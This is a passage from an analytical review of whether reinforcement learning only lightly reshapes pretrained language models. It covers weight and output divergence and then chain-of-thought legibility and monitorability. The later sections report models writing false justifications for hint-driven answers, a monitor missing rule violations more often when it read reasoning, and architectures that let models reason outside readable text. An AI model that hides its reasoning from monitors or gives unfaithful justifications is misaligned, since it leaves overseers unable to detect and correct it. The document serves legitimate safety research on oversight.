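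Another approach is to measure how probable the trained model's solutions are under the base model. The usual measure is perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average surprise per token. Yue and colleagues found that, on two AIME problems, the trained model's answers were about as probable under the base model as the likelier of the base model's own answers. Wu and colleagues instead measured perplexity on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. On olympiad problems that only ProRL had solved, such solutions already had fairly high probability per token under the starting model. Its perplexity was 1.41, which corresponds to a typical probability of 71% per token, and RL lowered it to 1.28.

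An average can, however, hide a single improbable token that the solution depends on. If a model gives 999 tokens a probability of 90% and one token a probability of one in a million, its perplexity is 1.13, compared with 1.11 without the rare token. The model would need about a million attempts to produce that token once. Evaluators should therefore check the least probable tokens as well as the average. Most of them will be unusual wording that doesn't matter, so the evaluator has to let the base model choose its own token at that point and see whether the solution still works. Zhang and colleagues' token replacements are a crude version of this test.

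Tasks that pretraining can't have covered, such as programming in a language invented after the developer collected its data, also give clearer evidence, because success on an old competition problem may reflect a partly memorized solution that RL made easier to recall. When a task combines two skills, the evaluator can measure each one separately. If the base model succeeds at each 90% of the time, it should do both in sequence about 81% of the time. If it manages only 10%, it lacks the ability to combine them, and an RL-trained model that reaches 81% has learned to do so.

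### What would count against the thin-layer view

The decisive experiment would start from a large base model fresh from pretraining, with as little text from RL-trained models in its data as possible, and apply RL without a teacher's solutions. The base model should be tested with good prompts, a forgiving answer format and a sampling method that discards no tokens. The result would count strongly against the ability claim if at least a tenth of the new tasks that the trained model solved contained a necessary step that the base model failed 10,000 times in a row and the trained model got right more than half the time. The base model's success rate on that step would then be below 0.03%, so RL would have raised it more than 1,600-fold, and compounding errors couldn't explain the difference because it occurs at a single step. The same result should hold for a second base model from another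 developer.

A result just short of these thresholds would still matter. Somebody who thinks RL has become more than a thin layer might give this outcome a 50% chance, and somebody who doesn't might give it 10%. Seeing it would then raise a researcher's confidence that RL has become more than a thin layer from 25% to about 63%, a much larger change than any reading of RL's compute share could justify. None of the experiments above meets the standard, although the programming tasks in *RL Grokking Recipe* would be a good place to start. Conversely, if the base model took every necessary step at least 1% of the time wherever the trained model succeeds, that would support the ability claim, even if the base model never finished a task.

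## How far training moves the weights and outputs away from the base model

Researchers check whether RL is a thin layer by measuring how far it moves a model's weights, its next-token probabilities, and the internal components that produce an answer. RL usually looks thin on all three measures, and much thinner than supervised fine-tuning. However, most of the models tested were small, and a small change can have a large effect.

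### Weights that appear not to move

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after RL and found that 68.5% to 96% of each model's weights had stayed the same to within 0.00001. The highest figure came from a method that learns from a fixed set of preferences. Among the four models that learned from their own attempts, the range was 68.5% to 86%, with DeepSeek-R1-Zero the highest. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. The team then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models scored at least as well as the originals, and their weights matched those of the originals to within 0.0001.

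Rounding accounts for much of this lack of change. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears in this format, although such changes still add up in a more precise copy used in training. For a weight of 0.02, the smallest visible change is about 0.00008. RL typically moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so the stored value would change only after about 26 steps in the same direction.

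Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in a more precise number format. The resulting models performed identically, but the sparsity (the large share of weights left unchanged) disappeared. That share therefore mainly measures how small RL's changes are, and is a poor guide to how many weights RL acts on. RL does still leave more weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounts with a test designed for bfloat16 and finds 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after RL, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. But a developer could change these shares substantially just by changing the learning rate.

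The percentages can also make the change seem smaller than it is. RL visibly altered 14% of the weights in R1-Zero, and the same share of a model with 100 billion parameters would be 14 billion weights.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that RL runs with different random seeds changed many of the same weights, with an overlap of about 60%, compared with 37% expected by chance. They suggest that the pretrained model contains a partly reusable subnetwork. That would fit the thin-layer view, but *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the updates of two RL models at the same layer point in almost unrelated directions. RL may tend to change the same parts of the model in different ways.

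### How few numbers RL needs

An update can touch every weight and still be simple. The rank of an update is the number of independent patterns it contains. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million weights, but a rank-1 update multiplies one column of numbers by one row, so 8,192 numbers determine all of it. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original matrix *W* and trains only two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

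*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compares LoRA with full training on mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. With a suitable learning rate, RL with rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak performance as RL on all the weights. In the larger Qwen3 experiments, low-rank and full training also produced the same backtracking and checking behaviors. In supervised training, low-rank adapters fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. These results agree with the argument that RL supplies few bits of information per attempt. Thinking Machines predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce R1-Zero.

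This is compatible with Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that RL updates had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, because rank counts every pattern, however weak. If one pattern has strength 100 and the other 4,095 have strength 0.1, the update has full rank although the first pattern makes up 99.6% of its squared size. *GeoRA* (2026) finds that real RL updates also have most of their size in a few leading patterns, though they are less lopsided than this example.

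*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) introduces TinyLoRA, a method that trains only a handful of numbers, which set the strengths of fixed random patterns throughout the network. Training 13 numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 numbers reached 83%.

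The headline gain is probably inflated. Elsewhere in the paper, the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, which leaves only three or four points for training to add. The gap between the two baselines may come from the prompt or the way the test was scored. The results on harder problems are more informative. These are average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Numbers trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
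|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

For the Instruct model, training 196 parameters recovered 87% of the gain from full training. For the Math model, it recovered only 29%, and even 100,000 parameters recovered only four fifths. The Math model had more to gain from RL, and achieving that gain took more capacity. The first and last rows come from another team's runs, so small differences mean little, but the gap between the two models is large.

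Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by giving longer answers. They caution that they tested only mathematics, and that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

These experiments show that a thin solution exists for these tasks, but not that ordinary RL finds it. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures, so two models with equal scores may have learned different things.

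### Divergence in the outputs

Distance between outputs is closer to what users and overseers care about, because two quite different sets of weights can produce the same text. The usual measure is KL divergence. If a trained model gives each possible output *x* a probability *P*(*x*) and the base model gives it *Q*(*x*), then

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) × ln(*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*))

The KL divergence of the trained model from the base model is zero when their output distributions are identical, and it becomes large when the trained model often writes things the base model would almost never write. Researchers estimate it by sampling answers from the trained model and averaging each answer's log-probability under the trained model minus its log-probability under the base model.

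Developers have often used KL divergence to hold a model near its starting point. As Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, sets out, training then maximises

average reward − *β* × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

where *β* sets the price of moving away, and the reference is usually the model as it stood before RL. The best possible result has a simple form. It multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(reward/*β*) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1.

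For example, a prompt might have two possible one-token answers, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 20% and B 80%, and only A earns a reward of 1. If *β* is 0.5, A's probability is multiplied by *e*², or 7.39, which gives 1.48 against B's 0.8. Rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives A 65%. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.47, so the objective is 0.65 − 0.5 × 0.47, or about 0.41. Keeping the reference probabilities would score 0.20, and always answering A would score slightly less than that, because the penalty would cancel most of the reward. If *β* is only 0.1, the penalty is smaller and A rises above 99.9%.

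If the reference model gives an answer with probability *p*, a model that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of −ln *p* from the reference model. That is 1.6 nats when *p* is 20% and 6.9 nats when *p* is 1 in 1,000. Likewise, if a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, any model that always solves it must have a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats from the base model on that problem.

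This minimum separates the movement that success requires from everything else RL changed. At a distance of 7, RL would have done little more than make the model's rare successes common, while a distance of 300 would mean that much else had changed too. The excess might only be a new style, so it needs closer examination before one concludes that it is evidence against the thin-layer view.

### Why RL stays close, and when it would not

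RL tends to keep a model near its starting point even without a penalty for moving away. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for both RL and supervised fine-tuning, and then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Both methods reached similar scores on the new tasks, but RL left the old skills almost intact, while supervised fine-tuning caused much more forgetting.

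KL divergence from the base model's outputs on the new task was the best predictor of forgetting. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%, which is another reason to rely more on output distance than on weight distance.

RL probably stays close to the starting model because it trains on the model's own attempts. When the team removed the penalty for wrong answers and rewarded only correct ones, RL still stayed close. A method that used both good and bad examples from other sources drifted about as far as supervised fine-tuning did. Each RL update reweights what the model already does, so when a task has several solutions, training tends to settle on one close to the starting model. The paper proves this for a simplified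 case.

This result supports the thin-layer view less strongly than it first seems to, because it describes which solution RL tends to find and sets no limit on how far RL can go. If every good solution to a task is far from the base model, even the nearest one is far away. That may be true of managing a software project for a week, whereas school mathematics has many good solutions close to what a pretrained model would already write. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know how the relationship behaves at the scale of leading models.

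### Which tokens change

Average divergence can hide where a model changed, so some researchers compare the base and trained models token by token. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) finds that RL on mathematics shifts the ranking of far fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning does, and that the shifts tend to fall on logical words such as "But" and "So".

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares two RL-trained versions of a 32-billion-parameter model with the base model, using the predictions each would make at every position in the RL-trained version's answers. The predictions had hardly changed at over 98% of positions in one version and over 83% in the other, which was trained with no KL penalty and looser limits on each update. Where the predictions diverged, RL had mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already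 candidates in the base model.

Replacing a small number of the trained model's tokens at these positions with the base model's choices reduced its accuracy to the base model's level. In Zhang and colleagues' reverse experiment, a few tokens from the RL model recovered most of its gain.

RL mostly promotes continuations that the base model already had among its candidates, as the thin-layer view predicts. This evidence is weaker for long tasks, because the probabilities of successive choices multiply. If a trained model takes the base model's second choice at 50 places, each with a base probability of 20%, the base model would follow the same path about once in 10³⁵ attempts. The base model might still succeed, since many other paths may work equally well, but RL can produce a path that the base model would almost never take, even when every step is familiar. The less constrained version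 also overrode some of the base model's confident predictions, and these changes are the ones to watch for signs that RL is becoming more than a thin layer.

### Changes inside the network

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) studies how training changes the role of attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. It traces the heads that contribute most to an answer, which form the model's circuit, and calls a head emergent if it appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's. Supervised fine-tuning added many emergent heads, and most of them lasted. RL added few, and these entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell.

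"Emergent" is a little misleading here, because training adds no heads to the network. Park and colleagues halved the output of the heads that emerged after 100 steps of RL, but did so in the model from before RL. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, so the heads seem to have been useful already. However, the drop amounts to only three problems out of 30, and the model's score on another mathematics test rose. Switching off emergent heads in two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions gave equally mixed results. AIME 2024 scores fell slightly in the smaller model and rose by 13 points in the larger. The method can show that RL makes few changes, but it can't yet reliably identify which of them matter.

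Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild the trained model from the base model. They sorted the trained model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a steering vector, a pattern that makes the base model take that kind of step when added to its internal activity. The base model then wrote the answers, and whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the trained model's internal activity determined which vector to add.

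In four pairs of base models and models trained purely with RL, steering the base model on 5% to 12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the gap on mathematics tests. The same method recovered 11% of the gap for models that had learned from a stronger model's solutions. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while supervised training on a stronger model's solutions teaches it new ones.

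This is some of the best evidence that RL's contribution is thin, but the trained model ran alongside the base model and chose every intervention. The timing therefore came from RL, and knowing when to check a result or give up on an approach is a large part of being good at mathematics. The experiment supports the claim that the steps come from pretraining, but it doesn't show how much of the skill lies in arranging them.

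### Small changes and large effects

Training only thirteen parameters can raise a model's score on competition mathematics, and an equally small update could presumably make it ruder or more willing to cheat. A small update therefore doesn't imply a small effect. Like the count of bits, the distance from the base model is better evidence of where a model's knowledge came from than of what the model aims at.

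A large distance from the base model can also overstate how much training has changed it. Weights may drift a long way without affecting behaviour, and a model can move far from its base in KL divergence just by opening every answer differently. These distances should be treated as weak evidence until someone has reversed the change and seen what is lost, as the Alibaba team did with individual tokens.

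Most of these experiments trained models of 32 billion parameters or fewer on mathematics for a few hundred or a few thousand steps. R1-Zero is the main exception among those that measured changes in weights. Mukherjee and colleagues put its run at about 8,000 steps, and 86% of its weights were unchanged. That run was over 20 times as long as another in which the unchanged share had fallen to about 80%. This suggests that long training needn't produce dense changes, though the two models differ in too many ways to be treated as points on one curve.

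Developers have also been removing the KL penalty. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi models from K2 to K3 use none in their agentic training. When his team trained agents to operate a computer terminal, they found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final recipe. These recipes now mostly guard against a gap between the model that generates the rollouts and the slightly newer one being trained. That keeps each update small but doesn't limit how far the model can move over many updates.

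Removing the KL penalty may matter less than expected. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 69.8% of weights stayed unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Lambert also shows a run of about a million attempts on a 7-billion-parameter model with no penalty, in which KL divergence rose at first and then fluctuated while the reward kept rising. A similar curve is missing for a leading model trained on tasks that take hours.

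### Why the curve matters more than the distance

A single measurement of a model's distance from its base is hard to interpret, because any training moves a model and more training usually moves it further. Two models might each differ from their base at 3% of token positions, but one may have stopped changing after a tenth of its RL while the other is still changing at an increasing rate. Distinguishing them requires plotting distance against RL compute for each model. Each curve should use checkpoints from a single run, with the same test problems, learning rate and number format throughout.

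Each measure also needs its own control:

- For rank, the useful quantity is the smallest adapter that matches full training at each level of RL compute. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) sets learning rates so that adapters of different sizes move the weights at equal speed, which makes such comparisons fairer. If rank 1 is enough early in a run but rank 64 is needed after a hundred times more RL, training is adding something that no longer fits in a thin update.
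- For divergence, the researcher should subtract the minimum distance that success requires, and run a second model on random rewards to see how much drift comes from noise. Random updates carry the weights only about ten times as far in a hundred times as many steps, while updates that all point the same way carry them a hundred times as far.
- For circuits, the quantity to plot is the share of RL's gain that steering the base model recovers. It would fall if RL began to build steps that the base model lacks, although it could also fall because 15 kinds of step are too few to describe a longer task.

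A fairly demanding sign would be a run in which RL compute grows a hundredfold, the recovered share falls from about three quarters to below a third, and at least a tenth of the tokens responsible for the gain lie outside the base model's top ten choices. The chance of seeing this might be 45% if RL has become more than a thin layer and 15% if it hasn't. With those estimates, seeing it would raise a researcher's confidence that RL is more than a thin layer from 25% to 50%. The measurements overlap too much to count as separate evidence.

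A developer should measure change from both the base model and the start of RL, because other training may come between them. Venhoff and colleagues' method recovered only about 20% of the gap between QwQ-32B and its base model, but QwQ-32B had learned from worked solutions before its RL. Someone who attributed the whole gap to RL would conclude that RL was no longer a thin layer, when supervised training may have supplied most of the gap.

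## Whether the model's written reasoning still reads like human reasoning

The first reasoning models wrote text that resembled a student's rough working, and their overseers came to depend on reading it. Since then, several models have mixed languages, used familiar words in unfamiliar senses, or written near-nonsense before reaching a correct answer. RL is a plausible cause of these changes. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing anything down, which causes similar alarm, but RL is a much poorer explanation for that.

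### What the reward leaves free

If reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, the model's reasoning stays readable because of a habit learned in pretraining. Two styles of writing that reach the right answer equally often receive the same average reward, even if one is clear English and the other mixes three languages. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* calls this habit a "natural language prior", which a model has because using words in their human senses helped it predict human text.

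The style can drift even if no other style works better. Each update makes every token of a successful rollout more probable, including tokens that didn't contribute to the success. Suppose four of eight rollouts succeed, and an odd phrase happens to appear in three of the successes and one of the failures. The average reward is 0.5, so the phrase gets three pushes of +0.5 and one of −0.5, a net push of +1 even though it didn't help. Over many batches, such accidents should roughly cancel. But if the phrase spreads by chance to nearly every rollout, there are almost no rollouts without it for comparison, so RL no longer removes it.

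Other pressures push in a definite direction. If a developer gives a reward of 1 for success and deducts 0.00001 for each token, cutting 3,000 tokens saves 0.03, so the model gains by cutting them unless its success rate falls by three percentage points or more. It can drop connecting words and explanations for a reader with little effect on that rate. An unusual notation might also help the model think. Chance, pressure to be brief and usefulness would all make the text less human, but only usefulness would suggest that RL had built its own way of reasoning.

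### Four properties that can change separately

A text is legible if a competent reader can follow it. This is separate from whether it uses words and grammar as people ordinarily do. Readers can learn to follow a mathematician's private abbreviations with some practice, while a grammatical English sentence can baffle everyone if its key word has acquired a new meaning.

Legible reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect the computation that produced the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers tested faithfulness in April 2025 by adding hints to exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models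 often wrote false justifications for those answers.

These percentages probably overstate the problem. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape a model's written steps even when the model doesn't mention it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

The amount of reasoning is how much the model writes, and developers now let users adjust it. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, counts five or six effort settings for each size of GPT-5.6, so a comparison between two models can easily end up measuring a difference in settings instead.

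Readable reasoning doesn't always help an overseer. The UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of simulated tasks in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records, so the size of the effect is uncertain. It also doesn't explain the difference, though a plausible explanation is that the monitor treated the written reasoning as true.

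### Mixed languages and strange words

The earliest clear case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose chains of thought DeepSeek reported in January 2025 were hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language, and said this slightly reduced performance. In a later test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency got steadily worse during RL without this reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

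This is good evidence that RL on answers can weaken a habit of human prose. It is weaker evidence of a new kind of reasoning, because R1-Zero had learned all the languages it mixed in pretraining. If mixing them had been essential to its reasoning, a reward for sticking to one should have reduced its performance more than it did.

OpenAI's o3 changed in a less obvious way. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI in 2025 to study o3's reasoning. They found ordinary English words, such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "illusions" and "marinade", used in odd places and apparently with unusual meanings. The model also wrote of "watchers", seemingly meaning whoever was overseeing it. These uses are harder to interpret than a switch between English and Chinese, which a bilingual reader can follow, because no dictionary records them. If such a word has a stable meaning,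 the model must have learned it in training, probably not from human text. But the word may also be a meaningless leftover, like the odd phrase in the example above, and we can't tell which by counting how often it appears.

Arun Jose's 2025 study of 14 reasoning models came closer to testing whether strange text helps models reach their answers. It found that RL often made the reasoning illegible, except in Claude models, although the final answers stayed readable. When Jose made the models answer from only the legible parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%. That suggests the illegible parts mattered, but the gaps left by deleting them could also have lowered accuracy. Among repeated attempts at the same question, the less legible ones were no more or less likely to be right. Legibility was worse on harder questions, so a test that gets harder each year would show a decline in legibility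 even in a model that had not changed.

Some gibberish is unrelated to training. A badly configured server can make R1 produce what looks like random words, in its answers as well as its reasoning. Researchers should therefore try to reproduce a striking example on a second installation before attributing it to the model.

*Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* reports that GPT-5 has also produced gibberish and that models often leave out important steps, but concludes that their reasoning is still mostly understandable where it matters. That seems a fair description of the public evidence. The examples are memorable, but few sources report how often they occur.

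### What developers report

System cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests and risks, contain little about how readable the model's reasoning is. The monitorability chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings for performance under normal and adversarial conditions and for an outside evaluation, but none for readability. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for developers to publish, one of which is how natural the reasoning looks. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none publishes all four. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) also calls for standard tests of clarity, coherence and faithfulness.

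OpenAI mainly reports monitorability, which is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes the tests. Some change the prompt and check whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought that the change affected the model. Others check whether the monitor can tell how the model reached its answer, or whether the result has a property such as a hidden flaw. OpenAI has included results from the full set in its system cards for o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so readers can compare generations.

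These scores measure style poorly, because a monitor may spot a forbidden action in half-legible notes and miss one in elegant prose. Still, they are some evidence of whether RL damages the reasoning, and the early results were fairly reassuring. Guan and colleagues followed two of OpenAI's large RL runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1, and found no material fall in average monitorability. But it did fall in some cases, such as science questions with a planted hint, where the model could manage with less reasoning and its chains of thought got shorter during training.

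*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that RLVR can make reasoning easier to monitor. It links the improvement to lower entropy, meaning that the model settles on a narrower and more predictable set of reasoning patterns. This fits the thin-layer view, since sharpening a habit learned from people should leave it recognisably human. But very hard training tasks brought almost no improvement, and training with longer contexts seemed to reduce the improvement even when performance rose. Leading developers use both, so the improvement may not hold at their scale.

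### OpenAI's November study

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), its broadest study of what makes chains of thought less useful to overseers. The study looks at the effects of pretraining, architecture, RL and training data written by other models. The business outlet Inc. Russia says it covers changes in training from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

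The study uses two proxies for monitorability. The first is how well a model performs without a chain of thought, because a monitor that reads reasoning has nothing to read if the model can do a dangerous task without writing any. Lower base-model loss and some architecture changes improve this performance. The second is control, meaning how well the model can follow instructions about how it writes its reasoning. Studies from 2026 disagree on how RL affects control. Pachocki and colleagues find that RL can increase it, while OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that it fell during RL on a small open model. Pachocki and colleagues call both proxies imperfect but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

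The result for pretraining is the most important one here, and it makes sense because people constantly leave out steps they find obvious. A model that predicts their writing better will therefore learn to take more steps silently, even without RL.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that base-model loss correlates strongly with what the finished models can do without a chain of thought. The post asks every leading developer to publish, as OpenAI has, how loss relates to the length of task that its models can complete without written reasoning. Anthropic sees a similar pattern. In IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally without showing it in the text.

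A correlation across model generations can't fully separate the effects of lower loss from those of better data and more RL. But if better pretraining can make written reasoning less transparent in this way at all, then less transparent reasoning is not by itself a sign that RL has become more than a thin layer.

To measure how much RL contributed to the change, a developer could test the base model and several RL checkpoints on the same problems with the chain of thought turned off. Suppose RL raises one model's score from 30% to 33% and the next generation's from 45% to 48%. RL adds three points in each generation, so the 15-point increase between the finished models comes entirely from the better base model. An evaluator who saw only the finished models would see the increase but couldn't tell where it came from.

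### Architectures that reason between the words

A model's architecture can also affect how much it has to write down. Each token passes through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many sequential steps of computation the model can do before it produces a token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text, because only there can the model store a result and continue from it. This argument made researchers hopeful that the hardest tasks, and so the most dangerous ones, would leave a readable trace.

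A model's opaque serial depth is the longest series of steps it can take without passing through readable text. In a network with 80 layers, one pass allows about 80 steps. If the network ran its middle 40 layers four times, it would get 200 steps (40 + 160) without any new parameters. Engineers call this technique recurrent depth, and a network built this way is a looped transformer.

In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with a new architecture that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that this, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Chivers (2026) raised the same worry in the headline *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts*. Because all language models do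 some computation that they never write down, the important change is in how much they can do before they have to write.

OpenAI attributes the decline to greater capability, and says that neither recurrent depth nor direct pressure on the chain of thought caused it, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card. The commentary objects that OpenAI has not considered the pretraining data, which may now include many descriptions of laboratories reading chains of thought. Pachocki and colleagues later found that some architectural changes do improve unwritten reasoning, which makes OpenAI's account harder to accept without numbers. Both can be true if Astra's loops contributed little compared with its lower loss. Checking this would take two models that differ only in their loops, and OpenAI is best placed to train them.

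None of these explanations requires RL to be more than a thin layer. A looped model that learned everything by predicting human text could still do more reasoning than an ordinary one without writing it out. The decline has continued since Astra's release. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that monitoring the newer model's chain of thought is less reliable in some tests.

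### Measurements that isolate RL

As with distance from the base model, the best comparison is between checkpoints from one run, using the same effort setting and instructions for each. Three measurements would be useful, and each has a flaw that another can partly correct.

The easiest measure to compute is how improbable the trained model's chains of thought are under the base model. The calculation is the same as for pretraining loss, but it is run on those chains of thought.

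The base model's average surprise at the trained model's text equals the KL divergence per token plus the trained model's uncertainty about what to write next. RL usually reduces that uncertainty, which can hide a change in style. For example, if the base model's surprise at its own text is 0.60, and a trained model has a divergence of 0.15 and an uncertainty of 0.20, the trained model's text scores only 0.35, lower than the base model's own text. If the divergence later rises to 0.70 and the uncertainty stays at 0.20, the score becomes 0.90. Researchers should therefore report divergence and uncertainty separately.

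Repetition also distorts the scores. If a model uses "marinade" forty times in one answer, the base model will assign the word a low probability at first and a much higher one by the tenth use, because it learns from the context. Scoring short passages separately reduces this effect. Scoring human-written working on the same problems in the same way would give a baseline.

The few published measurements, such as Yue and colleagues' check of two AIME problems, are mostly low. But they come from small models with modest amounts of RL, so they are weak evidence about o3 or its successors.

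Blind readability ratings are slower but closer to what overseers need. Readers get shuffled, unlabeled passages from different checkpoints. It is better to ask them what each passage establishes, or to have them choose the real next step from four candidates, than to have them rate clarity from 1 to 5, which would mostly measure polish. With 200 passages per checkpoint, a fall from 95% to 85% correct would be more than three times the standard error, so the study needn't be large. The passages should come from problems that every checkpoint solves. Otherwise, later checkpoints would contribute harder problems, and their reasoning would look worse for that reason alone.

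The paraphrase test is the most informative test of whether strange wording helps the model solve problems. A second model rewrites the chain of thought in plain language, keeping every stated step, and the trained model then finishes the problem from the rewritten version. If it does as well as before, the meaning people can read was enough, but if it does much worse, something in the original wording may have mattered.

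The result needs a comparison with the model's score when it gets no reasoning at all:

share preserved = (score with paraphrase − score with none) / (score with original − score with none)

Suppose the model scores 80% with its original reasoning and 74% with the paraphrase. If it scores 30% with no written reasoning, the paraphrase has preserved 88% of the benefit of reasoning. If it scores 72% with none, the paraphrase has preserved only 25%, although the drop is six points in both cases. In the second case, the original reasoning barely helped, and a few errors by the paraphraser could account for the whole drop.

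A low share may also mean that the second model misread the notation, or that the trained model does badly with any unfamiliar style. Having the second model rewrite clear reasoning from an early checkpoint would show how much the rewriting alone lowers performance. Another useful test would be to rewrite the late checkpoint's reasoning in a different but equally strange style. If the trained model performs well with that style but badly with plain English, unfamiliarity probably isn't the cause.

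### Rewards that keep the text tidy

Developers have good reasons to prevent these changes, but doing so makes the sign harder to see. DeepSeek's language reward is the simplest example. DeepSeek also fine-tuned R1 on thousands of readable solutions before its main RL stage, which gave it a cleaner starting point than R1-Zero had. Someone who looked only at R1 would think RL on answers had changed its prose much less than R1-Zero suggests.

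Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose a more general remedy in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, which is to reward chains of thought that are informative about the model's output. If an observer would give the output a one-in-eight chance before reading the reasoning and a one-in-two chance afterwards, the reasoning has supplied two bits of information about the output. The method needs no human labels or monitor, so the model isn't trained against the monitor that will later oversee it. They tested it on three models whose reasoning other kinds of training had made harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.

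That is encouraging for safety. It also means that readable reasoning in a finished model may come from a final repair stage, so evaluators have to examine checkpoints from before that stage to see what the main RL run did.

Training pressure on the written reasoning can help or harm, depending on how it fits with the reward for the answer. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* classifies pairs of rewards and tests the classification on a coding task and on tracking a series of coin flips. If writing clear steps helps the model get the right answer, rewarding those steps makes the reasoning more useful. The classification predicted how monitorability changed in the experiments, though both tasks were much simpler than the work that leading models now train on.

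Developers may also have applied such pressure by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the grading models had access to the chains of thought in some RL runs for recent OpenAI models. Anthropic made the same mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI argued that the accident had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Still, these runs are unreliable evidence of RL's natural effect on style, because a grader that gave tidy reasoning higher scores could have kept the text readable when a reward for answers alone would have let it drift.

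If pretraining text includes reasoning from earlier RL-trained models, the new base model has already learned their vocabulary and will assign it high probability. The surprise measurement could then show no change even though the reasoning had moved far from human writing over several generations of models. A base model pretrained on text from before reasoning models would be a better reference. It would also assign low probability to text about new facts and software, so recent human writing on the same subjects is needed as a control.

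### What reading would count

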